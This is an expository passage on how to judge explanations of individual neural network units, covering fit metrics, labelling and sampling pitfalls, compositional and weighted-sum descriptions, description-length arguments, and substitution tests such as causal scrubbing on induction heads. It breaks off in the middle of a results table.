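The audit also tested whether the network uses these neurons as their explanations suggest. For example, the model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Huang and colleagues replaced some neurons' activations on this prompt with the same neurons' activations on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron had such an effect, so they swapped groups of neurons with similar explanations. On most tasks, picking the group by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as picking neurons at random. Picking neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better. This suggests that the network does contain neurons that matter for these tasks, but that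 the explanations were a poor guide to which ones they are.

### Scores that overlook a bad fit

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of fit by deliberately damaging correct explanations. They started from inputs labelled for the concept a neuron responds to. In one test they removed half the positive labels at random, which makes the explanation too narrow. In the other they added as many false positive labels as there were true ones, which makes it too broad. A usable measure should give a lower score in both tests. Only five did so for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement.

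Bills and colleagues' score is a correlation, but their sample of inputs makes it too lenient. When Oikarinen and colleagues added the false labels, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons on a uniform sample, but for only 60% when half of the inputs came from the strongest activations and half were random. They think this is why the audit found such low figures for explanations that had scored so high. A common alternative is to show people the strongest inputs and ask whether each one fits the description. That method is even more lenient, since "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on dogs and cats.

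Such leniency matters because an over-broad description makes a unit look as though it does X badly. The neuron does not respond to bears or flamingos, which count as misses if it is judged as an animal detector. A lenient measure hides these misses. If a stricter measure reveals them, a researcher may blame the neuron when the problem is that the description "animal" is too broad.

Even a good measure can mislead if the test items give away the answer. Fuzzing, a popular test, gives a language model a description and a snippet of text with some tokens marked, and the model has to decide whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen examined 1,001 such runs on 500 latents of GPT-2 small, all stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and their descriptions. In 91% of the snippets on which a latent fired, its strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software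 had cut the snippet around it. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description or the text, reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. If the marks on non-firing snippets fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the models on only about half of the runs. Chen also did not find that the language models relied on the shortcut, or that it changed which latents scored as better explained. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the size of the scores than on their ranking, since a score of 0.84 is less impressive when a rule can score well without the description.

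Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score that such a rule achieves. Another useful control is to shuffle the descriptions so that each unit gets another unit's. One commercial model, tested on ordinary web text cut at random points, predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 from the right descriptions and 0.013 from shuffled ones. The descriptions clearly carried information about their latents, but a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Chen also cites a 2026 paper by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers scored well on the usual metrics. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned to do either X or X′.

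### A poor explanation

Some of the errors in Huang and colleagues' audit look like the description's fault. GPT-4 had described one neuron as firing on days of the week. It missed days that did not follow the word "on", and it fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. Its job seems to have more to do with "on" and a name than with the calendar. (The paper also lists "every Wednesday evening" as a hit for an explanation with the same wording, so if that is the same neuron, "on" is not the whole story.)

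Another explanation, written by GPT-4, was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in, for example, whether something was a "minor" or a "major" turning point. The neuron's activations were distributed similarly on both. "How big a change is" would have been no longer than GPT-4's description, and under it the firings on "major" changes would have counted as correct.

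The researchers read 100 explanations with extra firings and found opposites of this kind in at least six. In most of the errors they describe, the neurons instead fired on inputs that were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own. This suggests that the neuron responds to several concepts and the explanation covers one of them.

The choice between X and X′ is worth much thought only when X is about as good as a simple description of the unit can be. To check this, a researcher can compare several descriptions of the unit on text that none of the explainers saw. If another description is just as short and fits much better, the first one was at fault. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Standard software doesn't always test on unseen text. In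 delphi, a widely used package for this work, Chen found that the explainer had already received ten of the fifty test examples for each latent.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to make this comparison on a large scale. They collected descriptions from three language models for each of 16,384 latents and measured how far the descriptions agreed. A person then decides whether the descriptions missed something about the form of the words, such as a shared prefix, or about the context, such as a topic or tone. The scores can help with this decision. If a model can use a description to tell which passages make a latent fire, but not which words within them, the description probably has the right topic and the wrong detail.

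Kim and colleagues call a latent noisy and blame the sparse autoencoder if neither the person nor the three language models can find a pattern. That label is reasonable for sorting thousands of latents, but it shows only that the search failed. The three models may well miss the same patterns, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A latent with a precise but unfamiliar function would get the same label as one with no function.

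### Wrong labels for X

To count exceptions, someone has to decide which inputs belong to X, and small errors in those decisions have large effects when X is rare. Suppose a neuron detects French perfectly in a sample of 10,000 words, of which 1,000 are French. The model that labels the words is right 98% of the time, and it labels 20 French words as English and 180 English words as French. The neuron fires on 980 of the 1,160 words labeled French, so its recall appears to be 84.5%. It also appears to have 200 exceptions, as many as the faulty French unit in the earlier example, but all of them are labeling errors.

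Researchers can check for labelling errors by relabelling the exceptions by hand, without looking at the activations. In this example, showing that the neuron is not at fault takes 200 readings. Relabelling only the exceptions favours the unit, because it misses cases where the label and the activation are both wrong but agree. Researchers should therefore also relabel a random sample of the apparent successes in the same way.

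Huang and colleagues checked their own labels and found over 95% of the test sentences valid. Most of the mistakes concerned spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token, so they used a short program to label sentences for those explanations. They also removed sentences for which the explanation's wording was too ambiguous to determine a label. Such wording was common. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of all the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is similarly unclear which foods are related to pizza. These cases have no correct label. If two careful people keep disagreeing about how to label the same inputs, the description needs to be more precise before anyone can say that the unit departs from it.

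Oikarinen and colleagues point out that when a language model writes test sentences to order, the instruction for each sentence is an incomplete label of its content. A sentence written to illustrate "dog" is also about a pet, but it isn't labelled "pet". Such tests tend to favour descriptions that are too specific.

The activations can also be wrong. When Chen recomputed the activations of GPT-2 latents on stored snippets, they hardly matched the published ones, with a median correlation of 0.08. Chen had left out the special marker that opens a text. Without it, the first real word received the abnormally large vector that the marker normally gets, and accounted for most of the latents' total activation. Restoring the marker raised the correlation to 0.98. Without the comparison to the published values, the errors would have looked like many exceptions to the explanations rather than a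 software problem.

### A view limited to the strongest activations

An explainer given only a unit's top examples has no evidence about when the unit fires weakly, which probably accounts for some of the errors in the audit. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero, while half of the excerpts used to compute GPT-4's score came from the very top of the activation range. An input on which the neuron barely fired could therefore count as a full error in the audit but make almost no difference to the score.

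Recent protocols sample the whole range of activations. For each latent, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, then tests the description on separate articles. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's. The test includes inputs that don't activate the latent, some of them chosen to be hard because they activate a latent with a similar direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, also describes tests that combine new positive examples with hard negative ones. If a unit is thought to detect French, for example, Spanish text would be a harder negative than English text.

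*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a description predicts how strongly a latent fires. A model is given the description and a document and must predict the document's activation band, with one band for documents on which the latent didn't fire. On this test, a description that fits only the strongest cases gets little credit for distinguishing French documents from the rest unless it also distinguishes strong firing from weak.

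The most direct check is to measure the fit separately for each band of activation strength. Suppose "French" fits 98% of the inputs in a unit's top quarter of activations and 40% in its bottom quarter. The overall figure would suggest a mediocre French detector, but the breakdown shows that nearly all the misses occur when the unit fires weakly. The unit may not be bad at detecting French. Weak firing on Spanish and Italian would suggest that it responds to a family of languages by degrees, and weak firing on everything would look more like interference.

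### Too narrow a set of inputs

A description can fit both strong and weak activations and still hold only for the kind of text the researcher used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give the best-known example in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They treated each position in the 768-number vector that BERT's final layer outputs for a whole sentence as a neuron. Among questions from Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

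The researchers repeated the exercise with other neurons and four collections of text. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time and noted any pattern the sentences shared, without knowing whether they were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

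They also tried random directions, each a random mixture of all the neurons. Nobody would expect such mixtures to have a particular function, yet both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one corner of one region, and so resemble each other. Similarly, the ten northernmost villages in Italy are German-speaking and Alpine, while the ten northernmost in France are on or near the flat coast by Dunkirk. Someone who saw only the Italian list might conclude that latitude measures how German a place is.

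The annotators also contributed to the effect. Some found a pattern in little more than half of the sets they read, while another found more than one per set. The neurons still carried some meaning, although the top ten sentences were a bad way to discover it. For a small share of neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as activation rose, and this held in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

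A researcher with only the Quora questions would have said that neuron 221 detects questions about songs. On Wikipedia, the same researcher would have seen it fire on dates and might have called it a song detector with many false alarms. An X′ close to "songs" would not have helped, because the original label described the Quora collection more than the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets. Their random directions are also a useful check, because if a random mixture of neurons yields equally tidy patterns, such patterns are no evidence that a unit has a specific function.

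The problem goes beyond BERT. Chen, van der Ben and colleagues found in 2026 that the scores of sparse autoencoders depended more on the choice of text and on which examples were drawn than on the autoencoders' architecture.

A researcher who was at Anthropic in its early days has described a similar disappointment in an online discussion. The researcher studied how language models do arithmetic by running them only on arithmetic expressions, and immediately saw interesting patterns and began to form parts of an explanation. The explanation failed on the full range of training text, because all the components that had seemed to do arithmetic also did other things, and often mainly other things. The investigation was casual, and the comment gives no figures. But no number of arithmetic expressions could have revealed the problem, so the first check on such an explanation is to run the same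 components on ordinary text.

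## Does a richer description account for the exceptions or only fit them?

A researcher who has checked the labels, tried several wordings and run the unit on varied text may still find that it departs from X. The researcher can then add clauses to the description to cover the exceptions. Perhaps the unit detects French except in recipes, or French and also the names of cheeses. With enough clauses, though, a description can fit any unit, even one whose exceptions are pure chance, so a better fit doesn't by itself show that the unit is doing X′. The added clauses have to remove more exceptions than clauses of that length would remove by chance.

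### Formulas built from simple concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the search for such clauses. They studied a version of the image network ResNet-18 that recognises scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. Its last convolutional layer has 512 neurons, each with an activation at every position in the image. To describe the neurons, they used photographs in which every pixel is labelled with concepts such as "water", "blue" or "street", from a set of 1,105.

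They first turned each neuron's activations into yes or no. A neuron counts as firing on a pixel if its activation there is among its highest 0.5% over all pixels. They then compared the pixels on which the neuron fires with the pixels that carry a label, using intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in at least one of them).

The score is 1 when the two sets coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. For the invented French unit, X scores 850/1,050, or 0.81, and X′ scores 890/910, or 0.98.

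An earlier method, Network Dissection, described each unit by its best single concept. Mu and Andreas kept the ten best concepts, combined each with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, kept the ten best resulting formulas, and repeated this until the formulas reached a maximum length. For unit 483, the best single concept was "water", which scored 0.14. "Water OR river" scored 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16.

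The average score across all neurons rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a 68% increase, and formulas of more than ten concepts added little. Some rise was inevitable, because the search over formulas includes every single concept, so its best result can't score lower than the best single concept. Even at 0.099, the formula and the neuron agree on only a tenth of the pixels that either picks out.

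Some units improve much more than the average. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A ten-term formula scored 0.17. It listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excluded football fields. A person would call this a detector of sports fields. The formula fits much better than "bullring", but the formula and the unit still differ on about 83% of the pixels that either picks out, so most of the misfit remains unexplained.

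Mu and Andreas read the ten-term formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated things, such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". They relied on their own judgement, and people are good at finding patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found them even in random directions. Mu and Andreas also report that 97% of the neurons' three-term formulas were unique, compared with 42% of the single concepts, and take this as a sign of specialisation. But 1,105 concepts yield more than a billion three-term combinations, so two neurons that do nearly the same thing could easily get different formulas.

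### Whether each term earns its place

For unit 483, adding "river" and "NOT blue" raised the score by only 0.01 each. Elsewhere the paper reports a score of 0.13 for the full formula, and the gap between its two scores for that formula is larger than either gain. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the two terms belong in the description.

It also matters what a rise in IoU requires. Suppose a formula has the score s. Adding pixels to it raises the score whenever the neuron fires on more than s/(1 + s) of them, and removing pixels raises it whenever the neuron fires on less than that share. At s = 0.14 the threshold is about 12%. Here are invented pixel counts that would produce the three scores, for a neuron that fires on 1,000 pixels:

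| Formula | Pixels covered | Of these, neuron fires on | IoU | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1,280 | 280 | 0.14 | 1,720 |
| water OR river | 1,580 | 340 | 0.15 | 1,900 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1,280 | 320 | 0.16 | 1,640 |

Adding "river" to the description covers 300 new pixels, and the neuron fires on 60 of them. That is enough to raise the IoU, but the number of exceptions rises by 180, because it falls only if the neuron fires on more than half of the new pixels. Still, the neuron fires on a fifth of the river pixels, which is forty times its rate on the average pixel, so "river" is informative about the neuron even though it predicts poorly where the neuron fires.

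"NOT blue" reduces the exceptions in this example, and an experiment gives it some support. Unit 483 contributes strongly to the network's prediction of "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas recoloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto". It also changed in several other networks, which have no unit 483, and Mu and Andreas attribute this to a bias in the shared training data. This makes it credible that the network treats blue water differently, but it doesn't show that unit 483 is responsible. To show that, one would have to recolour the water and record the unit's activation.

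### Concepts that suppress a unit

A NOT term can mean either that the unit does not fire where the concept is present or that the concept actively lowers the unit's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, use "encoded absence" only for active suppression. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept for a given input if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation.

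Hesse and colleagues built a small example network by hand, modeled on a motion detector found in flies. One of its outputs subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. If this output is described as a detector of left-to-right motion, it fails whenever things move both ways at once. Adding "and nothing is moving right to left" makes the description predict those failures, and the output then works perfectly as a detector. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it most strongly would never think to add this clause, because those inputs show only left-to-right motion. Hesse and colleagues therefore also look for the inputs that produce the lowest activation, measured before negative values are set to zero. After that step, an input that suppresses the neuron looks the same as an irrelevant one.

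One experiment tested for suppression in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It took the 100 images that activated each neuron most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again. In VGG19, the average was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activate the neuron least. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. For several neurons that respond to one breed of dog, the suppressing patches came from a similar breed. If a neuron of this kind stays inactive on a picture of a border collie beside a Leonberger, it is not necessarily a bad collie detector, because the Leonberger may be suppressing it.

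Hesse and colleagues also tested the NOT terms that Mu and Andreas's method finds. In VGG19, the average was 2.51 with patches showing those concepts and 2.53 with random patches on the same neurons. In ResNet-50 there was no difference. The NOT terms described where the neurons happened not to fire, and most of them apparently had nothing to do with suppression.

This is a slightly unfair test of a term like "NOT blue", because the term is about the colour of the water, and a blue patch in the corner of a photograph doesn't change that. But anyone who uses a NOT term to explain a unit's misses should first add the concept to an input on which the unit fires, and include a random change as a control.

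### Weighted sums of concepts

Turning activations into yes or no discards all information about weak firing. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much that leaves out by setting each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every test image. The 0.2% of images with a neuron's highest activations accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the half with the weakest activations accounted for more than a fifth.

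They describe a neuron by a weighted sum,

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …,

where P(c | x) is the probability that the concept c is present in the image x, and s(x) is the predicted activation. Such a description can cover jobs that differ in strength. Neuron 136, for example, fires strongly on snow and skiing, with weights of 2.78 for "snowmobile" and 2.60 for "ski", and more weakly on dog-like animals. As a snow detector it would have a long tail of residuals on dogs, and the weighted sum predicts that tail. Oikarinen and Weng see two distinct roles here. Sled dogs might connect them, although the formula can't tell us.

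The method also limits each description to ten concepts. A first fit gives every concept a weight. A second search then adds concepts one at a time from the ten with the highest weights, stopping early if the next one doesn't improve the prediction by more than a set tolerance. A neuron with a simple job therefore gets a short description. The researcher chooses the tolerance, and a different one would change how many neurons appear to have a complicated job.

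A sum of separate concepts can't capture "water that isn't blue", because a negative weight on "blue" would lower the predicted activation on blue skies and blue cars as much as on blue water. Capturing it requires an AND, or a product of two terms.

### Counting the bits

All of these methods need a rule for when to stop adding terms. One that needs no arbitrary tolerance comes from information theory. Imagine sending someone a record of where the unit fired. You could send an explanation and then a list of the exceptions to it. The description length is the total number of bits in that message:

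description length = bits to state the explanation + log₂ C(n, k),

where n is the number of inputs, k is the number of exceptions, and C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k inputs out of n. (Stating k itself takes about a dozen bits, whichever explanation one uses.) A new clause makes the first part longer and is worth having only if it shortens the second part by more.

In 10,000 words, the invented French unit had 200 exceptions to X and 20 to X′. Listing 200 exceptions takes about 1,410 bits, and listing 20 takes about 205. X′ therefore gives the shorter message if stating it takes less than about 1,200 bits more than stating X.

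X′ is easily the better explanation by this measure, because the extra description it needs is far shorter than the allowance of about 1,200 bits. Picking one concept out of 1,105 takes about 10 bits. X′ puts "the next word is" in front of the concept "French", and choosing that modifier from a list of four thousand would take another 12 bits. Even if we spelled out the difference in ordinary characters at 8 bits each, we could use 150 of them.

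Now suppose the 200 exceptions were scattered at random. No short rule would pick them out, and a long rule that did would only restate the list of exceptions, using about the same 1,410 bits. The shortest message would then be X plus the list, and the natural reading would be that the unit detects French with some noise.

With about 200 exceptions on the list, removing one shortens the message by about 5.6 bits. A clause that takes 12 bits to state must therefore remove at least three exceptions to shorten the message overall. The clause "except the word *restaurant*" would lengthen the message if it removed only one exception, even though it is true.

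This count puts X at a slight disadvantage because it treats an exception as equally likely on any word, although the unit misses 15% of French words and fires on only about 0.6% of English ones. If the message lists the misses among the French words separately from the extra firings among the English words, the exceptions to X take about 1,050 bits and those to X′ about 190. This reduces the allowance for X′ to about 860 bits. X′ is still clearly better, but if the two were closer, a crude description of the noise could make an unnecessary clause look useful.

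The same refinement favours keeping "river" in the description of unit 483. On the invented counts, the term added 180 exceptions. But if the message includes how often the neuron fires inside and outside the formula, and encodes the firings using those rates, "river" saves about 270 bits and takes little more than 10 bits to describe. The real saving would be smaller, because this calculation treats the pixels as independent and neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Whether to keep the term depends on whether we want the description to predict firing or only the rate of firing.

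### Clauses fitted to accidents

A researcher who tries enough candidate clauses will find some that fit by luck. Suppose the French unit misses 15% of French words at random, and the researcher tries 1,000 small categories of word, each with three French examples in the sample. The probability that the unit misses all three words in a category is 0.15³, or about 0.0034, so we should expect it to miss every word in three or four categories. If one of them is cutlery, the researcher could report that the unit detects French words except those for cutlery.

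With the plain list of exceptions, this clause would save about 17 bits and take about 12 to state, so we would wrongly accept it. With the fairer code, it would save about 8 bits, less than the 10 needed to name one category out of a thousand. Counting the bits needed to name the category offsets the greater chance of finding a lucky match when searching so many.

A fresh sample is a more direct check. If it contains twenty French words for cutlery, the unit will fire on about seventeen of them. That makes three exceptions to X and seventeen to "French except for cutlery". This is why Oikarinen and Weng fit their weights on 70% of the images, use 10% for validation and keep 20% for testing.

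In the French example, X and X′ make different predictions for only 180 of the 10,000 words, so most of a new random sample wouldn't help the researcher choose between them. The researcher would do better to collect 100 new French words that come right before a switch to English. A unit that detects French with random misses should fire on about 85 of them, while a unit that predicts that the next word will be French should fire on almost none.

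### Covering a concept and matching it

Testing a description on fresh inputs of the same kind can still give a misleading result. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of inputs that fall under it, and compare this with the set of inputs on which the unit fires. They distinguish three ways a unit can fit a concept, the strictest of which goes beyond the data.

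A unit detects a concept if it fires on every input in the concept's set, even if it also fires on other inputs. Detection alone means little, because a unit that always fires detects every concept. A unit separates a concept if it also stays silent on everything else in the data. We can measure how far it falls short by the share of inputs that are in the concept's set or make the unit fire, but not both. For the French unit, this share is 2% under X and 0.2% under X′. Approximation makes the same comparison over a wider space of possible inputs, including ones unlike anything in the data.

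The difference matters for units that seem to track the first letter of a word. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they picked the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. That latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, which alone would have made the latent seem explained, but the rule's F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

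Zhang and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder has learned a nearby concept, roughly "the letter near the start". This is the right kind of X′ because it explains firings that would be errors under the first-letter description. But "near" is too vague to predict the latent's activation on a new token, and until someone defines it precisely, we can't count the new description's exceptions or measure its length in bits.

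A single unit can't isolate every concept. A latent in a standard sparse autoencoder fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of the model's activations. If other concepts surround the one we care about, no flat boundary can separate it from them all. Zhang and colleagues built artificial data with such a concept. The best single latent detected it with an F1 of 0.405, but requiring seven latents to fire together gave an F1 of 0.887. A richer description of one latent would mostly list the surrounding concepts on its side of the boundary. The latent is one part of a good detector, and describing the seven together would be shorter and more useful.

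### The choice of vocabulary

The number of bits in a description depends on the words we start with, so description length is a less objective test than it seems. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the classic form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds nobody has examined. "Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the date to define "green".

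The French unit has the same problem. A language could have a single word, say "prefrench", for any word followed by a French one. In that language X′ is one word long and X becomes "the previous word is prefrench", so X, the shorter explanation in English, is now the longer one.

For the French unit this makes no practical difference. Translating from one vocabulary to another costs at most the number of bits needed to define the new words, whatever the data. If that number is c, then for any explanation E

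L_A(E) ≤ L_B(E) + c,

where L_A and L_B are the lengths of E in the two vocabularies. Defining "prefrench" takes perhaps 20 bits, and the exceptions favour X′ by more than 800. With ten times as much text the advantage would be about ten times as large, while c would stay the same. The vocabulary can change the verdict only when the contest is close or the sample small.

Coining a word for the 200 exceptions doesn't shorten the explanation once the word's definition is counted. "French, apart from the grench words" is short and fits perfectly, but defining "grench" means listing the exceptions, which takes about 1,410 bits. The researcher should either fix the vocabulary before looking at the exceptions or count the definition of every new word as part of the explanation's length. This doesn't entirely solve the problem of "grue", since both colour words fit all the evidence collected before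 the date, and more evidence of the same kind will never separate them. We need an input on which their predictions differ, and with a network we can usually construct one.

In a more troubling version of the objection, the vocabulary that matters is the network's own. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* points out that a single word could in principle express the idea of almost any sentence or essay. Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. Mu and Andreas found a mild case in a neuron for which their best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures all contain vertical rails, but the label set had no entry for these, so the formula sounds like a jumble. About a third of the neurons they judged meaningful were of this kind.

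Finding a short rule that covers the exceptions and passes a fresh test is strong evidence for X′, since a short rule is unlikely to do so well by accident. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the exceptions are noise, as it was for the latents that Kim and colleagues called noisy. A failed search through 1,105 concepts is also weaker evidence than a failed search through a million.

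### Other reasons to prefer an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to list qualities we might want in an explanation besides fit and length. They cite a case in which two research teams explained the same model with contradictory mechanisms, and argue that the field needs agreed grounds for choosing between rival explanations.

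Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits. Conciseness is its length in bits, given a background theory that both sides accept. That theory serves as the vocabulary, so they openly concede Goodman's point. Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. These measures can conflict. A researcher might count the list of 200 exceptions as a single thing, which would make it parsimonious but not concise, since it takes 1,410 bits to write down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

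They also separate accuracy, the probability an explanation gives to the data it was made to fit, from fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data nobody had when they made it. "French except for cutlery" is more accurate than X and less fruitful. Their third main criterion, after simplicity and fruitfulness, is that an explanation should be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They define an explanation E as hard to vary if no small edit increases

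log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, this is the description length with its sign reversed, because an efficient code for the data needs −log₂ P(data | E) bits. So an explanation is hard to vary when no small change to its wording makes the whole message shorter. X′ meets this standard in the French example, since removing "the next word" would cost hundreds of bits. The cutlery clause doesn't, since under the fairer code we can delete it and save a few.

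Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field neglects another virtue on the list, unification, which is the use of one idea to explain many observations. Unification matters for choosing between X and X′ when several units have similar exceptions. If ten French units all went quiet just before a switch to English, the idea that the network predicts the language of the next word would explain all ten. A researcher who studied the units one by one might attribute each set of misses to noise, particularly if each set were small.

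Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not specify how much each virtue on their list counts. They accept that accuracy and simplicity can conflict, and suggest looking for explanations that can't improve on one without getting worse on the other. Both X and X′ could qualify as explanations of the French unit, since X is shorter and X′ is more accurate. Description length decides between them by measuring simplicity and accuracy on one scale, but this assumes that one bit used to state the explanation counts as much as one bit used to list the exceptions. Someone who needs a label they can read at a glance may reasonably prefer X.

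A short message can also be one that nobody understands. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* ties understanding closely to compression, but notes that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original file. It also holds that an explanation should match the steps a model takes to reach its output, as well as the output itself. Two formulas that predict exactly the same firings have the same list of exceptions, so counting bits favors the shorter formula. That is the wrong choice if the longer one describes what the network computes.

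## What happens when the explanation is put in place of the unit?

Counting exceptions also gives every wrongly predicted firing the same weight, even those that make no difference to the network. Researchers can learn more by replacing the unit's output with what the explanation predicts and measuring how well the network still predicts text.

They usually report the result as loss recovered. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact network, L₁ the loss after ablating the unit, and L_E the loss with the explanation in the unit's place. Then

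loss recovered = (L₁ − L_E) / (L₁ − L₀).

Suppose ablating the invented French unit raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, while replacing the unit with a small program that outputs 1 on every French word and 0 on every English word gives a loss of 2.04. The explanation "detects French" then recovers 60% of the increase in loss caused by ablation.

If the unit detects French with random misses, the program does the same job without the mistakes, so the network may predict text slightly better and the figure can exceed 100%. If the unit predicts that the next word will be French, the program wrongly outputs 1 on the 140 French words that come right before a switch to English, and the network loses information it was using. A figure below 100% therefore suggests that some of the exceptions were useful.

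This result isn't proof, because later layers may work less well when the unit outputs exactly 0 or 1 instead of the 0.9 or 0.05 they normally receive. A less disruptive test replaces the unit's activation on each French word with its activation on another French word chosen at random. The unit still misses about 15% of French words, but not the same ones. If the original misses were random, moving them doesn't change the loss on average, unless another part of the network was compensating for those particular misses. If they marked switches into English, the loss rises.

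### How an induction head works

The most thorough tests of this kind concern induction heads. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, a language model receives the name "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mrs. Durs" appears later, the model should predict "ley", because "ley" followed "urs" earlier. In general, after text of the form A B … A, the model predicts B.

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism for this that needs two attention heads in different layers. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before and adds the information "urs came before this" to the vector there. At the second "urs", an induction head in the later layer computes a query that matches the key at the first "ley", because that key now contains the information about "urs". The induction head therefore attends to "ley", and the value it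 reads there carries the token's identity to the second "urs", which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) looked for such heads in models with up to 40 layers, but identified them by their behaviour rather than this mechanism. It gave the models a repeated sequence of random tokens and scored each head on how strongly it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and how much its output raises that token's probability.

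Exact repetition is almost the only pattern a head can use in random tokens. A head that does something more complex on ordinary text may therefore do only induction on random tokens, much as neuron 221 in BERT looked like a song detector on questions from Quora. Scores on random tokens wouldn't reveal the more complex behavior. For example, some heads that score well also attend from a word to its translation when a text repeats a sentence in another language, even if the word order changes.

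### Redwood's test

Redwood Research, whose researchers doubted the French neuron, published a general procedure for such substitutions in 2022. *Causal Scrubbing* starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute what, and works out which activations could be swapped if the hypothesis were true. If an activation represents some property of the input, the procedure can replace it with the activation from any other input that has the property, as in the swap between French words. If a part of the network is irrelevant, the procedure can take its activation from any input. It makes all these swaps at once and compares the loss before and after. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so the test is harder to pass.

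Redwood's researchers applied it to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They used the attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. To choose these tokens, they checked where a predictor that uses earlier repetitions beats one that uses only how often each token follows another.

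At those positions the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads ran on an unrelated text instead, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation of the heads therefore has a difference of 0.053 to recover.

Under the simple account of induction, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at the relevant position, and their keys only on what the previous-token head copied there. Everything else that reaches the heads should be irrelevant, so the researchers took it from an unrelated text. The share of loss recovered was 90% when they did this to the values alone, 79% for the keys alone and 51% for the queries alone. With all three together it was only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

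They then revised the account four times:

| What the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
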